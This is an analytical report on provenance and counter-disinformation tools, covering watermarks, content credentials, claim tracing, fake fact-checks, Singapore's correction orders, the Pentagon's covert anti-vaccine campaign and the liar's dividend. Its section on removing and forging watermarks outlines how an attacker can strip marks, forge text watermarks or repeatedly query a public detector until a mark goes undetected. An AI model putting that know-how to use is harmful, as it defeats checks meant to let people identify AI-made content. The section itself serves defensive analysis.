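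Suppose γ, the share of words a watermark favors, is 0.5, and a 200-word text contains 130 favored words. An unmarked text would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Chance alone would produce at least 130 favored words in fewer than one text in 50,000. A 20-word post with the same proportion would contain 13 favored words, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 13 percent of the time. A watermark can therefore be much weaker evidence in a tweet than in an essay.

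Rewording weakens the watermark. If someone paraphrased the 200-word text so that half of the word choices no longer depended on the lists, it would have about 115 favored words, and z would be about 2.1. Roughly one in fifty unmarked texts would score that high by chance, so a university that accepted this as proof would falsely accuse many students.

A high z-score shows that a generator with this key probably produced much of the wording, but not whether the text is true or who asked for it. A low z-score shows even less, because the text may come from a person, a different generator, or a program whose owner switched off the watermark.

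### Removing and forging watermarks

Young and colleagues cite recent work in which researchers removed invisible watermarks from images almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and other work in which ordinary AI image editing broke watermarks that had survived conventional distortions. Visible watermarks are even easier to remove. Many tools for removing them from videos made with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, appeared soon after its release.

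An attacker can also use a watermark to discredit a genuine picture. Young and colleagues describe someone who uploads a real photo to an AI tool and makes a trivial change, such as filling in a patch of sky. The tool adds its watermark, and a simple checker reports that AI generated or modified the picture. As with flags on lightly edited texts, the result is technically right, but most people would conclude that the photo is fake. A politician's staff could do this to an embarrassing photo and circulate the marked copy to gain a liar's dividend, the benefit a liar gets from dismissing true evidence as fake.

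Content credentials offer some protection here, because a full manifest could show the original photo and the region that AI edited. Young and colleagues want validators to display both. But a feed that shows only an "AI" label would give the attacker what he wants.

A public watermark detector also helps attackers much more than a public signature checker does. An attacker can submit many altered copies of an image and keep one that the detector no longer recognizes. With a text watermark like the one above, anyone who has the detection key can also forge the mark by choosing favored words. Some companies therefore keep their detectors private or share them only with selected journalists and platforms. Young and colleagues advise adding safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a detector to the public.

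### Claim tracing

Signatures and watermarks concern files, so the signature on an article does little to help a reader judge whether a statement in it has good evidence behind it. Forethought's design for provenance tracing first splits a document into small claims and marks each one as fact or opinion, and as original or borrowed. The software then follows each claim's citations, and the citations in those sources, until it reaches the original data.

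Suppose an article says, "Studies show that a four-day week raises productivity by 40 percent, so the city should adopt it." Provenance-checking software separates the factual claim from the recommendation, then traces the claim to a newspaper story, a company's press release, and finally a one-month trial at one firm. The reader learns that "studies" refers to a single trial. She may also find that ten other articles rely on the same press release, so all eleven count as one piece of evidence. Tracing the claim doesn't show whether the firm measured productivity properly.

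Forethought sees no clear technical obstacle to building this but warns that errors could accumulate. If the software handles each step correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a chain of five steps entirely right about 77 percent of the time and a chain of ten about 60 percent. Readers can check a short chain by clicking the links, so they need the software most for long chains, where it is most likely to be wrong. Forethought's design includes no test of accuracy.

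The design would also score each source's reliability, which requires more judgment than following a citation. A company could make a claim look well supported by paying for several reports that cite one another. Forethought would have the software look for circular citations and adjust for known conflicts of interest, but the adjustment would not cover undisclosed payments. Whoever sets the scoring rules can also tilt the results, as with reliability ratings.

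Claim tracing uses no secret key, so nothing makes false evidence mathematically hard to produce. But like citation checkers, it is fairly safe to share because it rewards writers for citing accurately.

### Whom the record exposes

A provenance record that helps readers trace a picture can also help a government identify the photographer. Suppose a woman posts a signed photo of police beating a protester from an anonymous account, then posts a photo of her dog under her own name, signed with the same certificate. Anyone who compares the two can link the anonymous account to her. Even without the second photo, the authority that issued the certificate can recognize it, and a court or the police may be able to make the issuer identify her. The file may also contain the time and place the photo was taken.

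*Trustworthy by Design* introduces a July 2026 report by WITNESS, an organization that helps people document human rights abuses on video. The report uses seven adversarial scenarios to examine how content credentials could reveal people's identities, build profiles of their behavior and support surveillance. *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*, a summary by the law firm Marks & Clerk, mentions a scenario in which a government traces a documentary maker after she criticizes it. The scenarios are hypothetical, but they require little beyond what the system already stores.

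C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists the use of C2PA data to amplify surveillance and infer suspicious behavior among the possible harms. C2PA made the system opt-in, and an earlier revision of the specification removed fields that identified people. The World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, replies that companies could override these protections when they build their products. It also points out that some users want every file to identify its creator, while some creators want to stay anonymous. An add-on specification, Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, already lets named people sign in a way that makes their involvement hard to deny later. This helps artists whose work is stolen but endangers witnesses who sign under pressure.

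### Privacy options

Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, compares four ways to hide a signer.

| Method | Can viewers link two files by one signer? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Does the current standard support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer makes her own certificate and reuses it | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
| New certificate for each file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable signatures | No | No | No |
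| Zero-knowledge proof added after signing | No | No | Partly |

A self-made certificate suits an artist who wants people to recognize her work without knowing her name. It is less useful to a photographer in a war zone who wants to show that she works for a news agency, because nobody else has confirmed it. Google gives each Pixel 10 photo a new certificate, so viewers can't use the certificates to link someone's photo of a dog to the same person's photo of a protest, but the issuer still can.

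Unlinkable signatures and zero-knowledge proofs would let the photographer prove that some member of the agency took the picture, without even the agency being able to tell which one. This protects the agency too, since nobody can force it to reveal what it doesn't know. Paquin has built prototypes of both, but unlinkable signatures need a change to the standard, and current validators can't read a manifest made anonymous with a zero-knowledge proof. For now, people with the most to fear must either trust the issuer or leave the picture unsigned.

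Editors can also redact a manifest by removing assertions such as the location. Under the C2PA specification, the software must record the removal, and the record shows what kind of information was removed. The software can't remove the hash or the list of actions, since readers need them to check the file. This is a reasonable compromise for a newspaper, but a hostile government can infer from the record that the newspaper may still have the original location. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* also notes that if a watermark leads a validator to an earlier copy of the manifest, the removed information may reappear.

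Stripping provenance data from photos weakens the protection against fakes, but it sometimes protects people. If a protester's phone signs her photos without her noticing, a platform that discards the manifest may keep her safe. If platforms start preserving credentials, her phone's default settings will matter much more.

### When unsigned pictures become suspect

A missing credential gives little reason to doubt a picture today. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 news pictures are fake, none of the fakes has a valid credential, and photographers sign 5 percent of the 9,000 genuine ones. The unsigned pictures then include 8,550 genuine ones and 1,000 fakes, so about 10.5 percent of them are fake, compared with 10 percent of all pictures.

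If photographers signed 90 percent of 9,000 genuine pictures, 900 would remain unsigned, alongside 1,000 unsigned fakes. More than half of the unsigned pictures would then be fake, so readers would have good reason to doubt them. But the 900 genuine ones would include pictures by people with old phones and by those who couldn't safely sign. Widespread use of content credentials would therefore make genuine evidence from these people easier to dismiss.

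Young and colleagues expect readers to grow more skeptical of files without provenance as credentials spread, and they mention people who record atrocities without access to credentialing tools. Paquin expects platforms to flag or prioritize files with a verified origin. *Semantic Non-Assembly* describes a similar imbalance in legal settings, where pictures from participating manufacturers would come with a positive verification and other pictures wouldn't.

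A campaign could exploit this by demanding credentials for every damaging video of its candidate while publishing its own material with credentials. Claim tracing has the same weakness. Forethought suggests that a tracing system could treat AI answers without sources as weak evidence. That makes sense for a chatbot, but the same rule would penalize a newspaper for protecting a confidential source. A trusted organization can examine the original material privately and sign a statement that it has done so. This protects the source but requires readers to trust the organization.

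### Who issues the certificates

Every signature depends on someone deciding which signers to trust. C2PA maintains a list of approved certificate authorities that all its validators must recognize, although a company can add others to its own version. C2PA has more than 300 organizations, institutions and individuals as collaborators, but an 11-member steering committee governs it. The coalition is open in some respects, since anyone can use the specification without a license fee and any authority that meets the published rules can apply to join the list.

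Camera makers also help decide who can prove where a picture came from. Canon (2026) announced a service for news organizations that issues certificates, adds timestamps and verifies a picture's history. The service began in Europe, the Middle East and Africa with two camera models. A large agency can easily meet these conditions, but a freelancer with a different camera may have to work for someone who does.

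A government could pressure an authority to refuse certificates to an opposition newspaper or to revoke the ones it has. Marks & Clerk mention a scenario from the WITNESS report in which a government excludes someone from verifying content because of ideological differences. *Semantic Non-Assembly* also warns that state-linked or commercial groups have captured governing bodies close to journalism before. Stricter checks, which the Nikon case calls for, would strengthen this kind of pressure because they make revocation more effective against critics as well as compromised cameras. Publishing the reasons for each revocation and allowing appeals would help outsiders tell these cases apart.

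A signer can avoid the gatekeeper by making her own certificate, which Paquin suggests she could publish on her website. Readers who already trust the website could then check her pictures without going through an authority. This is closer to Buterin's aim of protection without central control, but it doesn't help readers who have never heard of her.

### How widely people use credentials

Leica released the first consumer camera with content credentials in October 2023. Nikon, Canon and Google followed with some models, and Adobe builds credentials into its editing software. OpenAI combines credentials with SynthID, Google's watermark, and runs a service that checks its outputs. Google puts SynthID in images from its own generators.

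These are counts of products, not pictures. None of the announcements gives the share of images that still have a credential when people see them, or how often platforms show it. Young and colleagues assume that most files will fail every provenance check until credentials are more common. They also found that platforms display provenance in very different ways, which makes it hard for readers to learn what a label means.

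Researchers could measure the gap directly by uploading the same 100 signed and 100 watermarked images to each large platform, then recording how many images keep the signal and how many are shown to readers with a label. They should repeat the test with genuine photos that have had a trivial AI edit. A platform that labels all of these "AI" would score well on coverage but still mislead people.

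### What the law now requires

Governments have begun to require provenance signals, mostly for AI-generated content. Young and colleagues describe the American and European requirements as of January 2026, when amendments to California's act were still in progress.

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI generators | Mark output so that machines can recognize it as AI-made | August 2026 |
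| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers of AI generators | Add a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one and provide a public checking tool | August 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect, keep and display standard provenance data | January 2027 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Makers of cameras and recorders | Give users the option to record provenance | January 2028, for devices made from then on |

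Marks & Clerk confirm that the European transparency rules came into force at the start of August 2026. The European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market more time, so older systems may have a later deadline. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as this is technically feasible. Young and colleagues doubt that it is feasible, because novices can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. If the public checking tool reads watermarks, attackers could also submit altered copies to it until it no longer detected the watermark. The tool is safer when it checks signatures.

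The duty on platforms may also lead them to display unreliable data. Ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit, could count as following a widely adopted standard even though nobody has signed it. An attacker could change the date on an old disaster photo and get the platform to show readers the false date. Young and colleagues want platforms to distinguish signed from unsigned provenance. The act does limit the privacy risk, because it only requires platforms to show "system provenance data", which it defines as data that can't reasonably be tied to a particular user.

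China's rules do less to separate information about a file from the identity of the person who made it. Its older regulation on synthetic media requires services to label AI-generated content and keep logs, and prohibits people from deleting the labels. More detailed measures, which took effect in September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, and platforms must check for the hidden ones. A hidden label gives the name or code of the service that made the file and can include a number for the file itself. Combined with the service's logs, that number could identify the person who made an anonymous satirical video.

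## Protective tools in the hands of governments and campaigns

Protective measures can serve the government's own ends in countries other than China, too. Russia has imitated fact-checkers, and the United States answered Chinese propaganda with a covert campaign of its own. Critics in Singapore say that ministers aim correction orders at them, which the government denies. Some also argue that a government whose own public is well protected will feel freer to mislead people in other countries.

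### Propaganda in the form of fact-checks

On February 23, 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Telegram channel called War on Fakes opened and gained 161 subscribers. Within two weeks it had more than 625,000, according to DFRLab's *Russian Telegram channel embraces fact-checking tropes to spread disinformation* (2022). It stamped images with the word "FAKE" in large red letters, as some fact-checkers do. In a review for the American fact-checking organization PolitiFact, *How 'War on Fakes' uses fact-checking to spread pro-Russia propaganda*, Romero (2022) reports that the supposed checks were full of falsehoods and that many shifted blame for atrocities from Russia to Ukraine. Russian ministries and embassies shared them.

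A red "fake" stamp on a post doesn't show that anyone checked the claim. DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* (2022) describes people sharing Russia's fake fact-checks as an "objective" source about the war in Ukraine. Parties in democracies have used the same tactic on a smaller scale. During a televised election debate in 2019, Britain's Conservative Party renamed its press office's Twitter account "factcheckUK" and used it to attack Labour.

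In April 2025, Russia's foreign ministry presented the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), whose acronym differs by one letter from that of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies independent fact-checkers. DW's *Is Russia's new fact-checking platform credible?* (2025) names its founders as the state news agency TASS and ANO Dialog, which the European Union sanctioned in 2023, partly for running the War on Fakes channel. One GFCN article cited a European survey to claim that only 14 percent of Romanians backed the EU's actions on Ukraine, but DW checked the survey and found that support was much higher.

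A year later, a Russian site promoting the GFCN illustrated an article with a picture of a conference room in which the network's initials appeared on the IFCN's logo. For *Come il "fact-checking" pro-Russia è stato tradito dall'IA* (2026), Open checked the picture for SynthID, Google's watermark, and the result indicated that Google's AI had generated or edited it. The watermark helped expose the picture but could not counter the articles.

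*It's not that simple, we don't know the whole truth* reports an experiment in wartime Russia that tested the effect of posts dismissing news stories as fake in autumn 2023. The 2,949 participants read a news story about a missile attack or inflation, slanted for or against the government. Some then read such a post about the story, in the style of either War on Fakes or an independent Russian fact-checker.

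Both styles of debunking made the story less credible, lowering ratings by an average of 0.25 points when the average rating was about 2.5 out of 4. The pro-government post about the missile attack had the largest effect, at 0.47 points. Seeing a story and its debunking also made people more inclined to call the war too complicated to know who was to blame, but only among critics of the government, who shifted by 0.36 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers tentatively suggest that doubt gives people an excuse to avoid a judgment that is risky to make.

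The independent style of debunking seems to have contributed to this too. On this evidence, the format is symmetric in Scott Alexander's sense, because it weakens its target whether or not the check is sound. The participants were more urban and educated than Russians as a whole. Each saw only one or two posts, which didn't change their general trust in the media, though months of such posts might have a larger effect.

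Copying a fact-checker's layout is easy for anyone, and takes less time than building a record of correcting one's own side. The director of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) told DW that fact-checkers must be free to publish findings that contradict the government, and doubted that the Russian network allows this. Even readers who know nothing about a topic can ask how often a fact-checker has corrected its funders.

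### Correction orders in Singapore

In Singapore, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), in force since October 2019, lets a minister order someone to post a correction. According to the country's digital ministry (MDDI, 2024), somebody must have communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore, and the minister must think that a correction is in the public interest. The speaker has to attach the correction notice but can leave the original post up. By July 2026, ministers had issued 146 of these directions, according to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). They had never used their power to order a speaker to stop repeating a claim, though the authorities had issued five orders blocking access to websites.

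The dispute over Singapore's fake news law is about who receives the orders. The South China Morning Post's *Singapore defends fake news law, saying it's a 'coincidence' that politicians targeted* reported that three of the law's first four uses involved the opposition and the fourth concerned a dissident in Australia. In Free Malaysia Today's *Coincidence that fake news law applied to politicians, S'pore minister says* (2020), the communications minister calls the pattern a "convergence, or coincidence".

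Goh (2024), in *Five years of Pofma*, counted 163 orders of all kinds under Singapore's online falsehoods law up to June 2024. The blogger Alex Tan and his pages received 27, the news site The Online Citizen and its successor 21, and Kenneth Jeyaretnam, who leads a small opposition party, 12. Together they account for 37 percent of the total. The authorities also issued 20 correction directions during the 2020 election campaign. But more than a quarter of all the orders concerned Covid-19, including a correction of a false report that the virus had closed a train station, which few people would call partisan.

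The government has defended the law on several grounds. MCI (2020), the ministry since renamed MDDI, told parliament that a correction direction puts the facts beside the original so that readers can compare them. It argued that the law should apply to people who spread falsehoods whatever their political affiliations. Ministers must state their reasons, and recipients can go to court quickly and cheaply. MDDI (2026) explained that The Online Citizen had to print a correction in a newspaper because the site and its affiliated pages had received 25 directions in six years and, in its view, kept publishing falsehoods. If a few people do repeat falsehoods more than others, a neutral enforcer would also correct them more often.

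Pritam Singh, who led the opposition Workers' Party, wanted courts to make the first decision. In *POFMA*, Singh (2020) gives an example in which the facts weren't really in dispute. Someone had compared $167 million in grants for Singaporean students with $238 million for foreign ones. The education ministry said the right comparison was with its whole subsidized budget of nearly $13 billion. Singh thought it was fairer to compare aid to one group with aid to the other, at all levels. The minister had, in effect, corrected someone's choice of comparison. The Online Citizen's *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026) makes a similar complaint, arguing that a minister treated the publication's inferences from official answers and enforcement patterns as false facts.

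Counting correction orders can't show whether ministers enforce the law selectively, because the count leaves out false statements that drew no order. Researchers could collect false claims by government supporters and opponents, match them for reach and subject, and compare how often each group had to post a correction. Matching for reach matters because prominent critics have large audiences, which is a legitimate reason to correct them first.

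Only the government can issue the orders, so a false statement by a minister gets a notice only if a minister orders one. Opponents can dispute the statement in public but can't attach a notice to it.

### Replying to propaganda with propaganda

In March 2020, Chinese officials claimed without evidence that an American service member might have brought Covid-19 to Wuhan, and suggested that the virus came from a US Army laboratory. Reuters reported in June 2024 that, instead of answering the false claim, the American military secretly ran an anti-vaccine campaign to undermine China (*Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*).

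Military staff and contractors in Tampa, Florida, posed as ordinary people abroad. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, almost all from the summer of 2020, that urged Filipinos to distrust Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. Accounts aimed at Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East claimed that Sinovac's vaccine contained pork gelatin, which the company denied. Sinovac's vaccine was the main one available in the Philippines for about a year.

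The first aim was partly defensive, to make sure people in the region understood where the virus came from. But a post calling the vaccine a possible "rat killer" didn't correct anything China had said. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," one senior officer told Reuters. A Filipino who believed every post would have known less about her choices than before, and because the posts used false names, she couldn't tell that the advice came from an interested party and discount it.

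The Pentagon's spokeswoman said that the military uses social media to counter malign influence, and pointed to China's disinformation about the virus. Even if that justified some reply to Beijing, patients in other countries bore the risk. Nobody knows how much harm the campaign did. In June 2021 the Philippines had fully vaccinated 2.1 million of its 114 million people, but many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a controversy over a dengue vaccine. Reuters also couldn't establish how many people saw the posts.

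A reply stays defensive if it answers the claim that provoked it and carries the sender's real name. The campaign met neither condition. The second is more useful in practice because outsiders can check it, and because senders will hesitate to claim that a vaccine kills if they have to sign the message.

### Warning people in advance

Prebunking warns people about a manipulation technique before they encounter it. Like a vaccine, it exposes them to a mild example, usually in a short video or game that also explains how the technique works.

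The largest test is by Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. They made videos about five manipulation techniques, including scapegoating and false choices between two extremes. In six controlled experiments with 6,464 people, those who watched a video became better at recognizing the technique and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The researchers then ran videos as advertisements on YouTube and tested 22,632 users with a single question. Recognition was about 5 percent higher among people who had seen the advertisement, a small gain, but the advertisements were cheap. The YouTube test took place within a day of viewing and measured whether people could identify a technique, not whether their beliefs changed.

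Critics suspect that such methods teach general distrust. Suppose that before a warning, people judge 60 of 100 false stories and 20 of 100 true ones to be false. If the figures afterward are 70 and 30, people have become more suspicious but no better at telling true stories from false ones. If the figures are 70 and 20, the warning has worked. A trial that uses only false stories would show the same success in both cases.

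Some evidence supports this worry. *It's not that simple, we don't know the whole truth* cites studies by Hoes and colleagues and by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham in which fact-checking or media training may have led people to doubt true stories. It compares its own results with a Russian survey in which general statements about disinformation lowered trust in the media, and cites work by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch in which warnings about disinformation raised support for restricting speech. A government that wants such restrictions therefore has a reason to issue more warnings than the danger justifies.

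Whether prebunking is itself persuasion depends mostly on how specific it is. Teaching people to notice scapegoating tries to change how they think, as any lesson does, but it applies to every party. The YouTube videos drew on popular films to avoid taking sides. If every example came from one party's speeches, the same lesson would be campaigning. A warning about a particular story is closer to persuasion. In February 2022 American officials announced that Russia was planning to film a fake attack as a pretext for invading Ukraine. They published no evidence for the film, so people had to take their word for it. A government could use an identical announcement to discredit genuine footage before it appeared.

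Prebunking still compares well with what the Pentagon did. Viewers of an open warning know who is speaking and can reject the lesson. If it teaches them to recognize manipulation techniques, they can also spot those techniques when the source of the warning uses them.

### Whether a shield at home makes attack safer

Strategists have long worried about missile defense, even though it sounds purely protective. If two countries refrain from attacking because each could retaliate, a country that could stop the other's retaliation would have less reason to refrain. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses partly for this reason.

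The same reasoning could apply to propaganda. Suppose a government would gain 6 from a campaign abroad but lose 10 at home when its rival replied in kind. The campaign isn't worth running. If a shield stops half of the reply, the loss falls to 5 and the campaign becomes worthwhile, although the shield itself deceives nobody. Russia's practice seems to fit this pattern. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* describes Russia using fact-checking both as a shield for its narratives at home and as a weapon against opponents.

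The argument holds only if fear of a reply was holding the attacker back, and there is little sign that it was. Chinese officials spread their story about the Army laboratory even though the United States could clearly answer it, and the Pentagon treated the story as a reason to escalate. One exchange is weak evidence, but propaganda has never had consequences nearly as terrible or as widely agreed on as those that make nuclear retaliation frightening.

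To work like a missile shield, a defense must also stop a rival's retaliation. Citizens who can check claims well are harder for a rival to fool, but they will still believe a true report about their own government's misconduct, so a rival can retaliate by telling the truth. Censorship and fake fact-checks are closer to a missile shield because they are meant to stop true reports as well. Even these offer incomplete protection, since a single debunking in the Russian experiment lowered a story's credibility only modestly.

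Open tools for detecting influence operations can also hinder those run by their own country. Facebook's staff easily spotted the Pentagon's fake accounts and warned the military in the summer of 2020. X linked more than 150 accounts to the US Central Command and its contractors, and researchers at Stanford University later flagged some of them publicly. Because a tool that detects coordinated accounts will find the home government's accounts if its operator is willing to look, a state that wants protection without this drawback has to control the operator too.

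The missile comparison gives reason to distrust defenses that a government controls and can exempt itself from, but little reason to distrust tools that citizens run for themselves. Nobody has tested the claim by comparing states' foreign campaigns before and after they tightened control at home. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because governments tend to do both when tensions rise.

In theory, sharing a protective tool would remove much of the advantage it gives. Vladimir Tabak, who heads both the GFCN and ANO Dialog, has offered Russia's neighbors a system for detecting synthetic content, according to 360.ru's *Странам СНГ предложили совместно выявлять фейки о выборах и миграции*. He also called for international rules on information like those on chemical weapons. But inspectors can recognize a chemical weapon, while Moscow and Brussels disagree on whether the GFCN produces fact-checking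 or propaganda. A neighbor that adopted Tabak's detector would depend on a Kremlin-aligned body to determine which videos of its own leaders were real.

### Dismissing real evidence as fake

People can exploit the liar's dividend, dismissing real evidence as fake, without using any tool, as long as the public knows that fakes exist. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake the crowd at her rally at Detroit's airport, though thousands of people had attended and news agencies had filmed them. In September 2025 he suggested that a video of someone dropping objects from a White House window was probably AI-generated, after his own staff had told reporters that it showed a maintenance contractor. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. Companies have also tried this. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers avoided confirming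 recorded statements by Elon Musk, arguing that famous people are often the targets of deepfakes, and a California judge rejected the argument.

As fake videos become more common, politicians can deny real ones more believably. Suppose 100 damaging videos of politicians appear and 5 are fake. The politicians in the fake videos all deny them, and 40 percent of those in the 95 real videos falsely call theirs fake. That makes 43 denials, and a voter should give each one about a 12 percent chance of being true. If 30 of the 100 videos are fake and the guilty lie at the same rate, there are 58 denials and about 52 percent are true.

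Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the effect in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real scandals, then an invented response from the politician involved. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologized or said nothing, and this held across party lines. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The false claims didn't reduce general trust in the media, which matches the Russian result.

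The finding about video is reassuring but may be out of date, because the experiments took place before anyone could make convincing fake video cheaply, when people had better reason to trust what they saw. Repeating the experiments now would show whether the finding still holds.

The Detroit claim was easy to refute because many cameras were there. A lone witness who films a beating would have a harder time refuting a claim that her video is fake, especially if signing it would put her at risk.

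Another remedy is to penalize false denials. "That video is fake" is a factual claim, and a reliability rating could include it like any other. In the example with 30 fakes, if only 10 percent of the guilty lied, there would be 37 denials, and about 81 percent of them would be true. Honest victims of deepfakes would gain most, because people would believe them. Like penalties for other lies, this fails if the politician's supporters don't care.

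### Which safeguards have worked

A government or campaign that runs a protective tool can publish its methods, use the tool on itself, let outside auditors inspect it and allow appeals. No controlled study appears to have compared these safeguards, so the evidence comes from individual cases.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public methods and sources | Misquoted data, weak rules | Choice of targets |
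| Equal application to the owner | One-sided targeting | Errors that hit both sides |
| Outside audit | Hidden accounts, tilted results | Harm done before the audit |
| Appeal | Wrong decisions that someone contests | People who give up or stay silent |

Tools with public methods have the best record. X's open code let outsiders find the weakness that made synthetic consensus possible, and X then changed the system. DW could refute the Romanian figures because the article named its source. Neither result depended on the owner's good faith, though X did have to fix the weakness itself. Publishing reasons helps less when the dispute is over which statements get corrected. Singapore's ministers explain each correction, but critics still ask about the corrections that ministers don't issue. Eugene Tan, a law professor whom Goh quotes, notes that people may assume a statement without a correction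 is probably true, as they may with a post that has no Community Note.

Applying the same standard to all parties addresses the complaint most directly, but there is hardly any evidence that it works. Independent fact-checkers are expected to cover claims across the political spectrum, but IFCN certification doesn't show whether meeting that standard affects what readers believe. In a simple trial, a panel from several parties could judge statements by ministers and their opponents with the names removed, and researchers could compare the panel's verdicts with the government's corrections.

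Outside scrutiny curbed the Pentagon's covert messaging, but slowly. After Facebook's first warning, the military made a promise it didn't keep. The National Security Council ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but some deceptive posts continued into that summer. An internal review followed and intensified after the Stanford report in 2022. The department then withdrew parts of a 2019 order that had let commanders bypass ambassadors, and restricted messages aimed at whole populations. But the review also faulted the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for hiding the accounts badly, and such findings can help the next covert campaign avoid detection. The same firm won a $493 million contract for influence work in February 2024.

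The Philippine case also offers some evidence for requiring consent beforehand. Before the 2019 order, commanders needed approval from embassy officials in peacetime. At least six senior diplomats responsible for the region objected to the operation, and Reuters reports that such opposition might have stopped it in earlier years. Once their approval was no longer required, the operation went ahead. The diplomats weren't especially good at spotting disinformation, but they were willing to refuse because they had to deal with the damage to relations with Manila.

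Appeals have had limited effect in Singapore. In 2021 the Court of Appeal set aside half of one correction direction, which had disputed the Singapore Democratic Party's claim about falling employment among local professionals, according to *Court of Appeal's Judgment on POFMA*, a statement by the party's lawyers, Eugene Thuraisingam LLP. The ministry had issued the direction in December 2019, and a general election took place before the court ruled.

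The same judgment made later challenges harder. The Singapore Judiciary's *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* explains that the recipient of a direction must prove that the minister was wrong. A direction can also stand if one reasonable reading of an ambiguous statement is false, whereas Forethought's design for reliability ratings would average over the plausible readings. Singh had objected in 2020 that the government holds most of the relevant data and that Singapore has no freedom of information law to force its release. An appeal protects a critic much better when the official who made the accusation has to disclose the relevant records.
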